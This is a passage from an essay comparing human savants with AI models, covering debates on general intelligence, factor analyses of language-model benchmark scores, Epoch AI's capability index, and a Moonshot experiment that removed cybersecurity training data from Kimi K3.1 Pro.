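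A bigger difference is that an autistic child absorbed in calendars still lives among people, furniture and weather, and learns a good deal about them, while the beam model was trained only on beams. Monotropism could explain why someone learns far more about one subject than about others, and it fits the evidence that savants become absorbed in their interests, but it can't explain a system that had only one subject to learn.

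Stockfish resembles one of Fodor's modules more closely than any savant skill does. It works fast on one type of information and has no other knowledge that could affect the moves it chooses.

Savants show that abilities can differ widely within a general learner. Because every savant has some general ability, they can't show whether a superb skill requires a minimum level of general intelligence, perhaps the IQ of about 50 that some surveys suggest. Stockfish plays chess at a superhuman level without being a general learner, which rules out such a minimum for chess, at least in machines.

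We can learn very little from a chess engine's success about how strongly chess skill depends on *g* in humans. Nobody can search 500 million positions a second, so a human player has to rely on something else, such as memory for patterns, planning or general reasoning. Psychologists have to test chess players to measure how much their skill depends on *g*.

### Whether specialists will stay ahead

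In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should specialize, so the system that predicts protein structures should not also do laundry. Their main argument is that capacity is limited, so a system that has to learn many tasks has less of it for each. Training on one task can also make the system worse at another.

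Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best for every possible problem. Those problems include ones with no pattern to learn, so the theorem supports their argument less than it seems to. Real tasks often have patterns in common, and they accept that learning several related tasks together can help.

The argument about capacity depends on the specialist and the generalist being the same size. Leitão Filho and colleagues state this condition, but their example does not meet it. They compare their beam model, which has 37.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), with a general model that has 175 billion. The general model could devote a thousandth of its parameters to beams and still have more than four times as many for them as the specialist. A specialist may well be cheaper for the same quality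 of work, but that would not make it the best at the task.

Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a general system might match a protein specialist if it developed a specialised part and sent protein questions there. Some large models already send different inputs to different parts of the network. This exception makes their argument hard to test, because a general system that beat every specialist could be counted as a collection of specialists.

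*AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2023) gives two examples of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called domain-specific superintelligence. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played only chess. AlphaZero, a later and stronger system, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. A more general method can therefore produce a better player, although AlphaZero's developers trained it separately for each game. Erler and Müller left open whether separate narrow superintelligences could coexist for long or whether general AI would soon follow.

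### Is human intelligence general?

LeCun also denies that humans are generally intelligent. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast in December 2025 that people only seem general to themselves. He gave chess as an example, saying "we suck" at it because we cannot hold enough possible moves in memory.

Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, but he is not good compared with a computer. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that we call him good only because other people are worse. In their view, evolution made humans good at surviving in the physical world and at learning related skills, but we don't notice the many things we cannot learn and mistake our range for generality.

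Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". A universal intelligence would do well at every possible task. Hassabis used "general" to describe a system that could in theory learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data. He thought human brains come close to this. He accepted that any real system has to specialise to some extent, but found it more remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

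Goldfeder and colleagues answered that humans are not general even in Hassabis's sense, because nobody has unlimited time and memory. For example, a person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out the chess program Stockfish's calculations by hand. But even at one position a minute, without sleep, it would take about 950 years to get through what the program can search in one second, so this ability has little practical value.

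Their other argument, that humans can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, is less convincing. Suppose a problem consists of 20 yes-or-no facts and a rule that turns them into a yes-or-no answer. The facts can combine in about a million ways, and the number of possible rules has more than 300,000 digits. Almost all of these rules have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise about a million answers, and failing to do that hardly counts against anyone's intelligence.

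Part of the disagreement is about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks that humans cannot do. Many people would call that general intelligence. They propose measuring it by how quickly a system learns something new, which seems better than counting the skills it already has.

Hassabis has the better case if the test is what people can learn. Evolution did not prepare anyone for the calendar, yet DG learned it with an IQ of 52. LeCun can reply that savant skills cluster in a few rule-bound fields, so even this kind of learning works better in some subjects than in others.

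DG also does better than a chess engine by LeCun's own standard for intelligence. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that LeCun thinks intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without training, not in stored knowledge or learned skills. Stockfish analyses new positions in almost every game, but they are always chess positions. DG had probably never had to work out a year's calendar from two weekdays before Kennedy and Squire asked him to, but he did it almost perfectly.

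## Whether abilities rise together in general AI models

Savants are surprising because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. To find out whether this is also true of AI, researchers have applied Spearman's method to general models, which can do many unrelated tasks. Most are large language models, neural networks trained to predict text. Each model takes the place of a person, and each benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, takes the place of a subtest. If the models that are best at algebra also tend to be best at history, the benchmarks correlate, and researchers can extract a general factor from them.

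### One factor or three

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, from school mathematics to summarising news stories. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. Three factors explained 82 per cent of the differences between models: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling, which means predicting ordinary text. These abilities did not always improve together, as models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling. However, the three factors fitted the scores poorly, and 29 models are very few for this kind of analysis.

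Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They began with 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-copies, which left 591. Scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics correlated at 0.73 on average, and a general factor explained 66 per cent of the variation, compared with the usual 40 to 50 per cent in people.

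These results conflict less than they seem to. Researchers often summarise scores with a first principal component, the weighted total that captures the most variation. It serves much the same purpose as a general factor. When 27 tasks correlate at 0.56 on average, this component must capture at least 58 per cent of the variation ((1 + 26 × 0.56) ÷ 27). Burnell and colleagues instead divided the variation among three correlated factors. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence, and AI may need a different set.

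Three later analyses also found a dominant first factor or component. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used recent benchmarks, including tests of programming and advanced mathematics, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten popular benchmarks, and Krakauer used five in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

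| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% (82% for all three factors) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least eight scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The highest percentages come from small sets of fairly similar tests. Ilić and Gignac, for example, used no spatial tests and acknowledged that this may have inflated their general factor. But similarity probably doesn't fully explain these percentages, since even the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

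Krakauer also divided models by release date. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models released from September 2024 onwards. This could mean that newer models are more specialised, but Krakauer accepted that so few models cannot confirm a change. With four models and four benchmarks, even unrelated scores would typically produce a first component that explained around 60 per cent of the variation.

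### A single score for each model

Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method places models and benchmarks on the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares this to chess websites that give puzzles ratings as well as players. In its basic form, the expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

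The difficulty is the capability at which a model should score 50 per cent, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 160 should score 73 per cent, and one with a capability of 174 should score 92 per cent. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the models' actual scores.

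In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 on Epoch AI's index, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI set the scale by giving two older models scores of 130 and 150. The index has no population average, so the score is not like an IQ of 174. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that the size of each step depends on the assumptions behind the index, as it does with IQ.

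The index is built on the assumption that one number can summarise a model, so its existence is not evidence for a general factor. The fact that this number predicts most of a model's benchmark scores well is better evidence. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field, much as NP scored low on an IQ test despite an exceptional ability.

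### Why the scores rise together

Release date alone can produce a general factor. Suppose two skills are unrelated among models released in the same year, and scores on each have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the average score on both rises by 10 points a year, the two skills will have a correlation of 0.89 across models from five successive years. Similarly, children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age.

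Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* found a median correlation of 0.73, but one of its benchmarks covered models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank similarly on almost any test. Release date cannot fully explain such correlations, though, because most of Ilić and Gignac's models appeared within a few months of each other.

Those models did differ greatly in size. The number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, so size could account for about 29 per cent of the variance in that factor. Larger models usually take more computing power to train. A developer that adds a large, varied collection of text to the training data will probably improve a model's performance in both history and law, even if the two skills have nothing else in common.

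Many models are also not independent data points, because developers often adapt an existing model instead of training a new one. Ilić and Gignac removed models with similar names and the same number of parameters, but adapted versions of one model can have quite different names, so some may have remained in the sample.

Epoch AI described two possible explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in either world.

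The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is slight evidence for the contingent world. Models that scored high on it were good at working independently on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, but this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI considered the evidence weak because the component was only borderline significant.

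A general factor in AI could come from developers spending money to improve all of a model's abilities at once. People's abilities correlate without such spending, so the general factor in people could have a different cause, such as the overlapping processes that Kovacs and Conway proposed. Researchers disagree about whether *g* in humans has a single cause, and correlations between AI benchmarks cannot settle that dispute.

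### What current models do well and badly

Factor analysis also cannot reveal a weakness that all models share. If every model's score on one benchmark fell by 20 points, the correlations would stay the same. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* also places people on its scale, and notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI.

Current models can do work in physics and mathematics that would challenge an expert. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and, in 30 hours, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check.

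Models can do the engineering that AI research requires, but they struggle with other important parts of it, such as inventing new methods. The AI company Prime Intellect had several models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, look for better ways to train AI. The models worked without internet access. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked best all resembled ones already published.

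The physics and training results come from different models, so they do not prove that any one model is this uneven. Very few people can invent a new training method, so failing at it is unlike a savant's difficulty with fastening a buckle or holding a conversation.

Ordinary paid work is a better comparison because many people can do it. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, from start to finish. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the best model completed 16.1 per cent of them in July 2026, up from 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work for the article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

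Claude Fable 5.2 is one of those two, so it can solve an open problem about black holes and still fall short at office work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, noted that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls the model "jagged AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence with uneven abilities.

Some of this unevenness probably comes from how developers train models. A computer can check calculations, so a model can practise millions of them. Checking whether an architect's client would like a drawing is much harder to automate. Savants also do best in fields with clear rules, but nobody picked those fields for them on the basis of how easy the answers were to check.

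### Taking hacking out of a model

Developers can train two versions of a model on different material and see which abilities change. Researchers cannot do the same with a child, such as by raising the child once with calendars and once without. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did something close to this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training, across hundreds of fields.

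Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, so it tried to limit misuse by removing cybersecurity material from the text and practice tasks used in the extra training. It kept general programming tasks. It also trained a version with the cybersecurity material left in.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot tested the effect. Each task concerned a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux operating system. The model received the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to exploit the flaw to run code of its own choosing.

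| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cybersecurity material | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the cybersecurity material | 90.5% |

The extra training raised the score by 57.2 points with the cybersecurity material and by 47.7 without it, so about five-sixths of the gain remained (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). But the model failed twice as many tasks without the material (19 per cent instead of 9.5).

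Hacking skill probably grew because hacking uses much the same skills as other programming. Someone who can read a large program, understand what it does and find mistakes in it already has most of what hacking requires. Moonshot had traced the growth to cybersecurity content in the text and practice tasks, but if that were the main cause, removing both should have prevented most of the gain.

There are other explanations:

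- Kimi K3 may already have known a lot about hacking. K3.1 Pro started from that model, so cuts to the later training could not remove anything K3 had learned before.
- The extra training may have taught the model to work through long tasks without giving up. This would raise its score on many tests, even if its knowledge of software stayed the same.
- Moonshot's cuts may have missed some relevant material. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company retained general coding skills, and ordinary programming involves finding and fixing flaws.
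- K3 may have been unusually bad at hacking for such an able model, which would exaggerate the gain. In a simulated attack on a company's network, CAISI, a US government body that tests AI, and its British counterpart found that K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may be the reason. If those answers contained little hacking, K3 would have had a gap that general training could quickly fill.

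Even if the main explanation is right, it is only weak evidence for a general factor covering all abilities. Hacking and programming are closely related, so any theory that includes a broad programming ability would predict this result. It would be much more surprising if removing cybersecurity material made the model worse at translating poetry.

To find out whether a model could be a savant at hacking, developers would instead have to keep the cybersecurity material in its training data, remove most of the other programming material, and test how well it could still hack. The Kimi result suggests that its hacking would get much worse.

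### Scoring AI on human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) defined artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the range and level of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. They scored AI systems on ten equally weighted abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which puts a general factor above broad abilities like those of Cattell and Horn. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 did well on mathematics and on reading and writing but got zero for storing new long-term memories.

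This method can reveal a weakness that every model shares, which is its main advantage over factor analysis. The total score is less informative, because a model with perfect scores on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would get 90 per cent. Whether that model could do a job would depend on which ability it lacked, just as a person who could remember nothing from one day to the next would struggle in almost any office.

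Goldfeder and colleagues call the definition inconsistent because they deny that human abilities are general. They also consider it too narrow because it leaves out useful things that people cannot do. The first objection hardly affects the tests, which would stay the same if the definition described "human-level" AI instead.

A more serious objection is that the ten categories come from studies of how abilities vary among people. Ilić and Gignac tried to fit four of these categories to their 591 models and failed. Knowledge and reading merged into one group, and mathematics did not form a separate group. The same test can also measure different things in people and in models. Digit span is a fair test of human short-term memory because most people can hold only about seven digits in mind, but a language model can repeat a list of hundreds because the list is still in its input.

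Practice causes a similar problem. As Krakauer recounts, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that enough training data can make a model skilled at a benchmark without giving it any general ability to reason. Ilić and Gignac likewise left open whether their general factor measured intelligence or achievement. The same difficulty arises with calendar savants, so Kennedy and Squire gave DG unfamiliar kinds of question. Testers would have to do the same for AI, but they rarely know everything in a model's training data.

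### How far models resemble savants

By human standards, current models are as uneven as many savants. A model can solve open problems about black holes and still fall short of an employer's ordinary standards, a combination that would be unusual in a person.

But a savant in the strict sense has low general ability and one or two outstanding skills, whereas the best models do well on most benchmarks and have particular gaps. Congenital amusia, a gap in otherwise normal abilities, is a closer human comparison. Of the savants described so far, the nearest match may be FC or M.A., who reasoned better than their IQs suggested, although their weak point was language, one of the models' main strengths.

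Savants are also exceptions among people, while models from different companies tend to share their strengths and weaknesses. A dog can follow a scent that no person can detect but cannot learn to read, and we don't call it a savant because other dogs are the same. A savant among AI models would be one whose abilities were far more uneven than those of other models. The strong correlations between benchmarks suggest that general models like this are rare, though developers could build one on purpose.

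Savants and models also acquire their skills differently. Nobody designed DG's training, and he kept what he learned. Memorising the dates of 1993 required him to retain new information, an ability on which GPT-5 scored zero.
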